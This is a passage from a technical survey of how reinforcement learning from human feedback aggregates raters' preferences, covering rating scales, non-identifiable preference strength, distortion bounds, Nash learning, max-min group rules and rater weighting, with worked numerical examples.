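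To rule this out, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a requirement that adding an answer nearly identical to an existing one should give the two nearly the same score and hardly change the others. The standard fit fails this requirement, but a weighted version of the loss meets it if raters' preferences change only gradually between similar answers. Each answer's weight depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so the four versions of B would share roughly the weight of one. As Halpern and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between answers. A measure that treats a blunt refusal and a sympathetic one as nearly the same gives them less weight than one that treats them as different.

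### Why a common rating scale is not enough

Developers could instead ask raters to score each answer from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. This was the usual way to evaluate text-writing systems when Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examined it using utility theory in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). They objected that raters using the same scale may use different parts of it. One may give scores from 0 to 10 and another from 90 to 100.

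Such a shift does no harm if both people rate the same texts, but it matters if the strict rater gets one system's texts and the lenient rater gets the other's. A stretch matters in either case. Suppose Ann uses the whole scale and gives A 60 and B 40, while Bo only uses the range from 45 to 55 and gives A 45 and B 55. A wins with an average of 52.5 to B's 47.5, although Ann's scores differ by only a fifth of Ann's range and Bo's differ by the whole of Bo's range.

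Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a 2003 result by Craig Boutilier, which allows averaging if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two scores. Evaluators of machine translation can come close to meeting this condition by showing everyone a correct translation and a hopeless one, but for stories or conversation there is no single best text to show. Even where everyone agrees on the end points, fixing their scores only applies the zero-one rule again. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also doubt that dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, the equal-variance rule, would solve the problem, since the steps on a rater's scale may be unequal.

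Coarse scales add a further error. A rater might judge texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5, then round up to a whole number. If all of one system's texts are worth 3.0 to her, they get 3s. If half of another system's texts are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, they get 3s and 4s. The second system then has a higher average rating (3.5 against 3) even though its average quality is lower (2.6 against 3.0).

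In their own experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked raters to judge stories by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. They expected five results, including that raters would prefer each model to the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale confirmed two. Raters' estimates of how likely they were to prefer one system's stories to another's confirmed all five. This is good evidence against the five-point scale, if the expectations were correct. But these estimates measure how often a rater would prefer a system, not how strongly. Averaging them counts each rater equally but doesn't show who has more at stake.

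### Who the raters are

Raters who supply more labels get more weight, so it matters who does the labelling. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is unusually informative about its raters. Its 1,500 participants, all English-speaking crowdworkers, held 8,011 conversations with language models and gave 68,371 scores to the models' responses. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the participants came from 75 countries and were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research. The participants also described their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They include samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

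The British and American samples make up 40 per cent of the participants, while the two countries have about 5 per cent of the world's population. The samples are also the same size, although the United States has about five times as many people as Britain. Matching a sample to the census gives groups within a country their proper share, but it doesn't do the same for countries within the world, and it can't make up for leaving out people who don't do online piecework. Anyone who pools the whole dataset adopts these proportions and also gives more weight to participants who scored more responses. But researchers can choose other weights, because PRISM links every score to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it.

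Participants also use the scale differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only which of two responses each person scored higher, but they then lose any information in the size of the gap.

Rawat argues that a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining their views, not the preferences of society. Working out that rule for a commercial system would require knowing how many labels each group of raters supplied, on which subjects, and whether the developer took majority votes first. This information would not be enough if a language model did some of the labelling. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model uses a short list of written principles to judge which answers are less harmful. The weight given to different people's views then depends on who wrote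 the principles and how the model learned to apply them.

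## What raters' choices reveal about strength of preference, 2024 to 2026

A developer who knows how many labels each rater supplied can give every rater the same weight. But equal weights don't show how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another, and nobody can work out which answer has the highest total utility without knowing that. The table describes two populations that compare answers y and y′. All raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and a unit of utility means the same for each of them.

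| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer y | 60%, by 1 unit | 23.8%, by 5 units |
| Raters who prefer y′ | 40%, by 5 units | 76.2%, by 1 unit |
| Comparisons that y wins | 44% | 44% |
| Average gain from choosing y | −1.4 | +0.43 |

A rater who prefers an answer by 1 unit picks it 73.1 per cent of the time, and one who prefers it by 5 units picks it 99.3 per cent of the time. In the first population, 60 per cent of raters prefer y by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer y′ by 5, so y's share is 0.6 × 73.1 + 0.4 × 0.7. In the second, 23.8 per cent prefer y by 5 units and 76.2 per cent prefer y′ by 1, so y's share is 0.238 × 99.3 + 0.762 × 26.9. Both shares come to 44.1 per cent. A developer who sees only these shares has to treat the two populations alike, although y′ is the better answer for the first and y for the second. Statisticians would call the better answer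 non-identifiable here, because even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot determine it.

The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 1 unit moves a rater's choices 23 percentage points from an even split, while a preference of 5 units moves them only 49 points, so the stronger preference counts about twice as much as the weaker one instead of five times as much. If the chance of choosing y rose in a straight line with the strength of the preference, y's share of wins would reveal the average gain. Halpern and colleagues point out that any other curve causes the same problem, including the extreme case of raters who always pick their favourite.

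Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in *The Sign Estimator* where the loss has no upper limit. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer one answer by 1 unit and 30 per cent prefer the alternative by 100. The first answer wins just over 51 per cent of comparisons, so a standard reward model scores it higher, although choosing it leaves the average rater 29.3 units worse off. The raters who care most still influence the model, but their influence stops growing once they pick the same answer every time. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that standard training ignores these raters is therefore too strong.

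### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad such mistakes can get. They measure a training method by its distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best answer, while one with a distortion of 4 may achieve only a quarter of the highest average utility.

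In the model, each rater's utility from any answer lies between 0 and 1. Raters choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β, which measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. With β = 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

No method can avoid some distortion if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose there are a hundred answers and β = 5. A fifth of the raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others 0.08. But every pair of answers splits the raters almost exactly evenly, because the few strong preferences for the special answer balance the many weak ones against it. The developer can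 only guess, and will nearly always end up with 0.08. Gölz and colleagues show that with enough answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5.

The standard method, which trains a reward model on pooled comparisons, does worse than this minimum. If developers maximize the reward model's score without constraint, the language model gives only the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most the square of the minimum, and for large β it is at least about β, which is about twice the minimum.

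| β | How often a rater picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent, because their inconsistencies are the only sign of how strongly they feel. If everyone always picked their favourite, a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

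The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model can make the loss in average utility much larger. Suppose β = 5 and 3 per cent of raters value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0, while the other 97 per cent value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. If the starting model hardly ever produces c, the penalty means that training can only shift the model between a and b. Answer a has an average utility of 0.19 and b only 0.03. But if nearly all the comparisons in the data are against c, the reward model scores b higher than a, because b beats c 3.6 per cent of the time and a beats c 3.2 per cent of the time. With β = 10, a similar case can reduce average utility by a factor of more than 600. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with β.

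This example depends on an unusual dataset, in which raters mostly judge an answer that the model almost never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares one author with the original paper, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. If the compared answers come from the starting model and the developers cap extreme scores, the distortion of reward-model training is within a constant factor of the best possible. The exponential result is therefore a good reason to collect comparisons of answers that the model produces, rather than to abandon reward models.

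Public rankings of language models have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers to their question from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and uses these choices to fit a single Bradley-Terry score to each model. Gölz and colleagues note that the top-ranked model may be considerably less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one, and that the ranking can depend heavily on which models the site pairs most often.

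### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum distortion. It uses no scores and treats training as a game between two language models. Both models answer the same question, and the winner is the one whose answer a randomly chosen rater is more likely to prefer. The developer looks for a model that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. Because both players have the same options, there is always a model that wins at least half the time, on average, against every opponent.

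For a single question, this means choosing a lottery over answers, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier case where 60 per cent of raters rank A first but the pooled reward model scores B higher, Nash learning picks A. If the majorities form a circle, as they do for Ann, Bo and Cal, the lottery picks each of the three answers a third of the time. Language models can produce too many answers for developers to solve the game exactly, so they approximate the solution by training a model against versions of itself.

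The proof of the distortion bound is short. The winning model beats every permitted opponent at least half the time, so it also does so against the model with the highest average utility. For β = 5, the logistic curve is never steeper than 1.25 per unit of utility, and even the largest possible difference moves the chance by 0.493. It follows that a rater's chance of preferring the Nash model's answer exceeds one half by at most

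1.25 × (utility of that answer) − 0.493 × (utility of the best model's answer).

Averaged over all raters and answers, this cannot be negative, because the Nash model wins at least half the time. The best model's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.5, times the Nash model's. The argument works regardless of how closely the developers tie the model to its starting point or how they choose the pairs.

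Nash learning does not measure how strongly raters feel, so it picks y′ in both of the populations at the start of this section, which is the wrong choice for the second. If we divide those utilities by 5 to fit the scale and set each rater's less preferred answer at 0, the second population gets an average utility of 0.15 when 0.24 was possible. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is never much worse than this. It is also a worst-case result, so we can't use it to determine which method produces more welfare with ordinary raters and questions.

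### What a scale from 0 to 1 assumes

All these bounds require every rater's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Gölz and colleagues call this weaker than the usual assumptions in research on distortion, such as the zero-one rule. It is mathematically weaker, since some raters may use only a small part of the range, but it requires a more demanding comparison between people. If Ann's utilities run from 0 to 1 and Bo's from 0 to 0.1, the theorem assumes that she really has ten times as much at stake.

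Each rater's utilities could instead be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Relative utilitarianism maximises the average of utilities rescaled in this way, so a low distortion would mean that a method comes close to giving everyone an equal say. However, this would rule out the example with a hundred answers, because most of its raters use only a tenth of the scale.

If the numbers do represent welfare, the upper limit of 1 has to be high enough for whoever has the most at stake. Suppose Ann picks her favourite answer over her least favourite 99.3 per cent of the time, and Bo's range of welfare is ten times as wide as hers. If Bo's utilities fill the scale, Ann's reach only 0.1, and β has to be 50 to explain her choices. The best possible guarantee then drops from about 40 per cent of attainable welfare to 4 per cent.

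Distortion is a ratio, so it also requires utility to have a meaningful zero. If the best answer has an average utility of 0.4 and the chosen one 0.1, the ratio is 4. If everyone gets 0.4 more utility from both answers, the ratio falls to 1.6, although the loss is still 0.3 and raters would make the same choices. Finally, the common β implies that people who choose equally consistently have the same amount at stake, which again assumes that a just noticeable difference is worth the same to everyone.

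### Assuming symmetry, or asking more

Aouad and colleagues avoid the non-identifiability by assuming that raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that as many people like an answer more than average by a given amount as like it less by that amount. An answer then has the higher average utility exactly when it wins more than half of its comparisons. Their sign estimator trains the reward model to put as many pairs as possible in the order that raters chose, ignoring the size of the gap in scores.

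Tests of the sign estimator used simulated people modelled on real ones and did not require symmetry. The angle between the direction in which the reward model pushes and the direction that the average of everyone's utilities would favour fell from 63 degrees with standard training to 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly fell from 12 to 8 per cent. This is a useful improvement for a small change in the training formula. But the symmetry assumption excludes the case that worries people most, in which a few raters care a great deal and the rest hardly at all. The sign estimator picks y′ in both of the opening populations, as Nash learning does.

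Aouad and colleagues justify their goal of maximising average utility by Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine how much each person counts.

A developer can also ask each rater more than one question. If the raters in the opening example compared y and y′ twice, with independent errors, 24 per cent of the first population and 30 per cent of the second would give two different answers. The developer could therefore tell the two populations apart, provided that it recorded which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population, if utility is a weighted sum of known features of the text and some further conditions hold.

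With that information, developers could also pursue aims other than the largest total utility. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about the worse off would choose the first. Developers cannot detect this difference from one comparison per rater, because the raters split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared which answer they got.

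Asking each rater more questions helps only if the method takes into account how that rater's answers relate to one another. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound on distortion still applies to many rules, including the Borda count and Nash learning, when each rater makes several comparisons, because these rules only add up wins.

Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also identify the mix of preferences under suitable conditions. If everyone had the same utilities, adding a third answer would take votes from the first two in proportion to their original shares, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. If it takes votes mainly from one of them, the same people must like both that answer and the third.

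Response times are even easier to collect, since software can record them without asking raters anything. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, as it may in happiness surveys. But raters also take longer over long or difficult texts, and some read slowly, so a developer would have to allow for both. Even then, a rater's speed and consistency would show only how strong a preference is compared with that rater's other preferences. To compare raters, the developer would also have to assume that the same speed or error rate means the same welfare for each of them.

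### Asking what an answer is worth in money

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out that a rater's choice between two answers doesn't show how important the question is. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error, which a rater values at 100, while another slightly improves two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far better overall. They prove that no method can always choose the better model from such wins and losses alone, because two people can agree about every pair and still disagree about which questions matter. Repeating a comparison may not help, because raters can be as consistent about spelling as about medical advice.

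Raters therefore stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five people gave over 25,000 such judgments, which took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than ordinary comparisons. The reward model, or the language model itself, then learns to make the difference between the two answers' scores match the stated amount.

In a small test, each training method had to choose between two models that differed on only three questions. Training on money amounts picked the model that raters said they preferred overall 90 per cent of the time, and training on plain choices did so 83 per cent of the time. In full training of a language model, both methods favoured the answer that raters preferred in just over half of new cases. When each case counted in proportion to the stated amount, the figures were 56.7 per cent for money amounts and 52.8 per cent for plain choices.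 Where the better answer was better mainly in style, plain choices scored higher, at 66.7 per cent against 55.6 per cent. Training on money amounts therefore shifted the model's preferences from style to substance, as intended.

These results show that amounts of money carry information about one person's priorities, but they don't show whether those amounts can be used to compare different people. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility rises linearly with money, so that a dollar is worth the same however much someone has. Suppose Ann, with an income of $200,000, would pay $10 for a more elegant answer, and Bo, with $20,000, would pay $3 for one that gets the dose of his medicine right. In dollars, her preference counts more than three times as much as his. But if a dollar matters ten times as much to Bo, as in the example of the compensation test, his preference is three times as strong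 as hers. None of the experiments compares richer and poorer raters.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. If a lower income shrinks all of Bo's amounts in the same proportion, this removes the effect of income. But this division is also the equal-variance rule, so it removes real differences in how much people care. They justify the division with a theorem that multiplying all utilities by a positive constant changes nothing, but the theorem holds only if the constant is the same for every rater.

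According to a footnote in their paper, the aim is to satisfy the developer's preference, not to combine those of different people. This avoids the problem by giving up the comparison between people. The five raters are then, in effect, instruments for measuring one preference, and dividing by the standard deviation is a way to calibrate them. This is consistent, but asking a rater what she herself would pay is an odd way to measure what the developer wants. Anyone who used the method to give the public a say would have to correct for income, for example with the weights that governments use in cost-benefit analysis.

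The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay. In part of the dataset, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement, which was set at 1, rather than in dollars. This avoids the effect of income differences but assumes that the reference improvement is worth the same to everybody.

### Do the choices express preferences at all?

Every method described so far treats a rater's choice as evidence of a preference, perhaps with some error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether choices reflect preferences before combining them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many Americans gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions again later.

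Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of them. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the share was 36 per cent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in other words.

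They then took the 44 cases in PRISM where the repeated text was identical and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57 per cent of these reflected no real opinion, and that in 32 per cent the rater had formed a view on the spot. The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so the first figure does not mean that most ratings reflect no real opinion. A score out of 100 is also harder to repeat than a choice between two answers, so these figures may overstate the problem for pairwise comparisons.

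Random answers would do limited harm to pooled comparisons. If a third of raters answered at random, y′ would still beat y, but by a smaller margin. Random answers would do more harm to methods that infer strength of preference from consistency. Answers that depend on the wording are worse, because their errors don't cancel out.

The errors in PluriHarms may well not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. The scale may explain part of the link, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering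 raters this way produces better reward models. Until someone shows that it does, removing the less consistent raters just gives no weight to people who find fewer things harmful.

A rater with firm views may still think that more than one answer is right. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia including Sabah and Sarawak dates from 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer. For each of 107 questions, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians judged which of three answers were acceptable. For 79 per cent of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

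That figure doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers to accept. They accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often accept several answers when the form allows it, which a forced choice would hide.

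If a rater would be content with either of two answers, which one the model gives has little effect on welfare, but a forced choice still records one as the winner. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable would avoid this. The developer would then need to know whether raters apply the same standard, because Ann may accept anything that is not harmful while Bo accepts only what he would have written himself.

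## Rules that weight raters or groups differently, 2022 to 2026

Even when developers know how strongly each rater prefers an answer, they must still choose how to combine the raters' preferences. If a developer pools all the labels, each rater's weight is their share of the labels. The alternatives make the rule explicit, often by learning a separate reward model for each rater or group and then combining the scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proposal by Michiel Bakker and others to learn several reward functions. Rawat also mentions 2024 work by Park and others on personalised rewards and ways of combining them, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

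### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues apply maximin to groups of raters. Their program assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer trains the language model to maximise

min over groups g of (average score that group g's reward model gives the answers),

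minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each round of training finds the group with the lowest average score and tries to raise it.

The experiments used simulated raters. In the largest, GPT-4 played people with different tastes. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from two groups predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group had ten times as many raters as the second, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent.

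Language models trained with the max-min rule beat the starting model in 54.5 to 60 per cent of comparisons for every group tested. Models trained on pooled data, in which the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, beat it in 45 to 46 per cent of comparisons for the minority groups. But the max-min models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size. Compared with pooling equal groups, max-min training gained 1 to 2 percentage points for one group in each pair and 2 to 8 for the other. With 50 test instructions and GPT-4 as the judge, the smaller gains could easily be chance.

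The method also works less well for small groups, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that a minority needs to supply about 20 per cent of the data before it does nearly as well as the majority. Their method shares features across the groups' reward models, while each group keeps its own weights on them. In a simulation with film reviews, a minority that supplied 1 per cent of the data scored 0.69 with shared features and 0.59 without, compared with 0.81 when the developer knew everyone's true preferences. On school mathematics problems, sharing helped minorities of up to 10 per cent, but the older method did better at 15 and 20 per cent.

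Another remedy is to collect more labels where they would help most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes choosing whom to ask next based on how asking them would affect welfare across different kinds of people. Developers also have to decide what to measure. *APPA* (2026), a method that adjusts the balance between groups during training, reports both the average group score and the lowest. Each group's score is itself an average over test questions, so it can be high even if the model does badly on the few questions that group cares about most.

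The max-min rule requires comparing the groups' levels of welfare. Raters' choices cannot reveal these levels because, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise choices identify only differences between scores. Whoever sets the zero point of each group's scale therefore helps decide which group counts as worst served.

Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the group with the lowest score is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most evenly. This describes a group with mild preferences, so the rule might protect the people with the least at stake. But the claim cannot hold for every choice of zero, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group scores lowest without changing any group's ideal model.

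### Sums, products and limits on harm

Max-min is one of several ways to combine separate scores. *Who Should We Listen to More?* describes work from 2024 in which Zhong and others learn a reward for each party and then maximise the sum, the product or the lowest of these rewards. The table reuses the example from Halpern and colleagues, in which y gives everyone a score of 2, while y′ gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. Ann represents the raters who get 3 from y′, and Bo represents those who get 1.

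| Change to the scales | Ann, Bo from y | Ann, Bo from y′ | Sum for y, y′ | Product for y, y′ | Lowest for y, y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Ann's numbers times 10 | 20, 2 | 30, 1 | 22, 31 | 40, 30 | 2, 1 |
| Bo's numbers plus 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 8, 9 | 2, 3 |

The sums tie on the original numbers, but the product ranks y higher because it is larger when the same total is spread more evenly. As in Baccelli's example, changing one person's unit does not affect the product's ranking, but the product needs a meaningful zero for each person, and adding 2 to Bo's utilities makes it rank y′ higher. The ranking by sum changes with Ann's unit but not with Bo's zero. The max-min ranking also switches when Bo's zero moves, and it can change with a person's unit too.

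A developer could score the starting model's answers as zero for each person, then multiply people's gains over that baseline. This works only if nobody loses, since two losses multiplied together would count as a gain.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's gain or loss relative to a model that chooses between two answers by tossing a coin. They maximise a weighted sum of these gains and losses, and show how to limit how much anyone may lose. Suppose Ann prefers A to B by 6 units and Bo prefers B to A by 4. Always giving A puts Ann 3 units above the coin toss and Bo 2 below it, for a total gain of 1. If nobody may lose more than 1 unit, the model can give A at most 75 per cent of the time. At that rate, Ann gains 1.5 and Bo loses 1, for a total gain of 0.5. The limit applies to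 a person's average over all questions, so gains on other questions could offset Bo's loss on this one. Setting the same limit for everyone still requires units that are comparable between people.

Rules that add up reported utilities also give people a reason to exaggerate. If Bo claimed that his preference was worth 7 units, the sum would favour B. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, gives nobody a reason to lie. It also doesn't compare welfare, so Bo's preference has the same chance of being followed whether a cup of tea or a broken leg is at stake.

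### How the choice of groups becomes a choice of weights

Suppose that we can compare everyone's utility, and that a hundred raters get the following amounts from two answers.

| Raters | Utility from A | Utility from B |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

The average is 9.65 for A and 4.65 for B. Max-min compares the groups' averages instead, so its choice depends on who belongs to which group.

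| Division into groups | Lowest group average for A | Lowest group average for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 raters alone, the other 95 together | 3 | 4 | B |
| The 5, the 10 and the 85 separately | 3 | 2 | A |
| The 5 joined with 15 of the 85, the other 80 together | 8.25 | 4.6 | A |

In the first division, five of the 100 raters decide the result. They gain 1 unit each, while the other 95 lose more than 5 each on average. The choice changes if the large group is split so that ten people who would do even worse under B form their own group. It also changes if the small group is merged with some of the majority, because the others' high scores offset the low ones. Everyone's utilities are the same in all three divisions, so the way the groups are drawn sets the weights.

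Grouping people by their choices instead of their age or ethnicity does not remove this problem, because the developer still chooses the number of groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Halpern and colleagues, warns that very small groups leave too little data, while large ones can hide differences among their members. The paper's method skips the grouping and fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match how raters split on each pair of answers. A developer who draws one model from the set for each answer would give 5 per cent of the raters roughly 5 per cent of the influence.

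*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) limits how far each group's welfare can fall below the best that group could have had. The groups may overlap, so a retired nurse can count both as a nurse and as a pensioner. Because each group has its own benchmark, nobody has to decide which group is worst off. The guarantee is strongest for groups whose members nearly agree on what is best, and much weaker for groups with mixed preferences.

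### Matching the raters to a population

A developer who only wants to correct an unrepresentative sample can keep one reward model and reweight the labels. Suppose 80 per cent of the raters are under 40, but only half of the population is. If 70 per cent of the younger raters and 20 per cent of the older ones prefer A to B, A wins 60 per cent of the pooled comparisons. To match the population, the developer gives each younger rater a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older rater 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A's share falls to 45 per cent, and B wins.

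This weighting is meant to count each person in the population equally, instead of each rater, and does not compare anyone's welfare. It assumes that older raters resemble older people who do not rate, which is doubtful if all the raters do online piecework. Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. With the weights above, a hundred raters give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

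Matching on several characteristics at once leaves few people in each group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) records raters' gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation. If each had five categories, there would be 625 combinations, and even PRISM's 1,500 participants would average only two or three people per combination.

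An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues with simulated raters suggests how much the mix of raters can matter. Going from a ten-to-one majority to equal numbers raised the reward model's accuracy for the smaller group by 28 points and lowered it for the larger one by 5. But the experiment changed the number of raters in each group, and giving more weight to a few people's labels provides less information than asking more people.

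### A test with real raters

Simulated raters have clear preferences because researchers assign them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead used the Machine Deliberation dataset, which records each real rater's labels separately. The baseline was a Bradley-Terry fit with a weighted sum of fixed features, an approach that can reverse even unanimous judgments. The paper's method chooses the feature weights with a penalty for reversing majority and unanimous judgments, and produced 16.12 per cent fewer reversals than the baseline.

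This is useful evidence that the standard fit departs from raters' shared judgments more than necessary. However, the test measures what the method is designed to improve, not whether anyone is better off. Majority judgments also don't help a minority that loses every vote. Chakraborty et al. and Mukherjee et al. used simulated minorities, so the benefits they report for small groups still need to be tested on real people.

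### Should some raters count for more?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to giving all recorded preferences the same weight. They point out that a rater's answer may have little to do with their own welfare. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure their enjoyment but does not settle whether the model should write them. Judgments about harm often concern other people. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their labels will probably cause harm.

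Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the raters whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. In cases of serious disagreement, a developer might give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection, and copyright holders might get a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate the rule for combining judgments from the moral standard it serves. Someone who thinks that equal amounts of welfare count equally can therefore weight raters unequally if this gives a better estimate of welfare.

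The argument is strongest when there is a fact to get right. Suppose a pharmacist judges correctly 90 per cent of the time whether a dose is dangerous, and three other raters do so 60 per cent of the time. The pharmacist says it is dangerous and the other three say it is safe. If their errors are independent and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the dose is dangerous are

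(0.9 × 0.4³) / (0.1 × 0.6³) ≈ 2.7,

or about 73 per cent. It would take six such raters to outweigh the pharmacist. An equal vote would call the dose safe.

Max-min training does not answer this objection to equal weights, because the worst-served group may be the one with prejudiced preferences. The rule would then train the model to please that group.

The main reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that someone must have the authority to set unequal weights. A developer can check the pharmacist's record against known cases, but has no such cases for testing who best judges whether a joke is demeaning. Establishing who is most affected is hardly easier, since several groups could claim to be in a dispute over how a model should discuss abortion. Whoever ruled on their claims would have more influence than any rater. Edgeworth's extra votes for people with a greater capacity for happiness show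 how easily such weights can reflect the prejudices of the people who assign them.

Equal weights are still not neutral, since developers decide whom to recruit and which questions to ask. But an equal-weight rule is easy to check and leaves less room for favouritism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system. Such an agreement could give unequal weights the authority they lack, for instance by letting pharmacists judge doses. But the negotiators would need a rule for settling their own disagreements, and that rule could hardly give some of them extra votes for expertise before they had agreed to it.

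### Personalised reward models and shared decisions

A developer can also use separate reward models for different groups instead of one for everyone. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 liked concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model predicted 46.9 per cent of the test choices, while separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9 per cent. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

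Gopinadh and colleagues blame the single model's failure on majority dominance, but each group had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The single model also did worse than chance, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. They did not train a language model on the scores, so the experiment shows only that separate models can predict conflicting tastes better than a single model.

Few raters supply enough labels to train a reward model of their own. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) therefore learns a few scores that all raters share, and gives each rater a set of weights on them that add up to 1. One shared score might reward brevity and another detail. The resulting personal models act as a jury. Making the weights add up to 1 is itself a normalisation, because no juror can put more weight than another on every score.

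*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this choice explicit, and notes that people's weights must be normalised in the same way before they are averaged. Suppose Ann thinks only survival should decide who gets a heart, while Bo cares equally about survival and time spent waiting. One patient is 10 points ahead on survival, and the other is 27 points ahead on waiting time.

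| Rule for each person's weights | Ann | Bo | Average | First patient's advantage | Second patient's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.35 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
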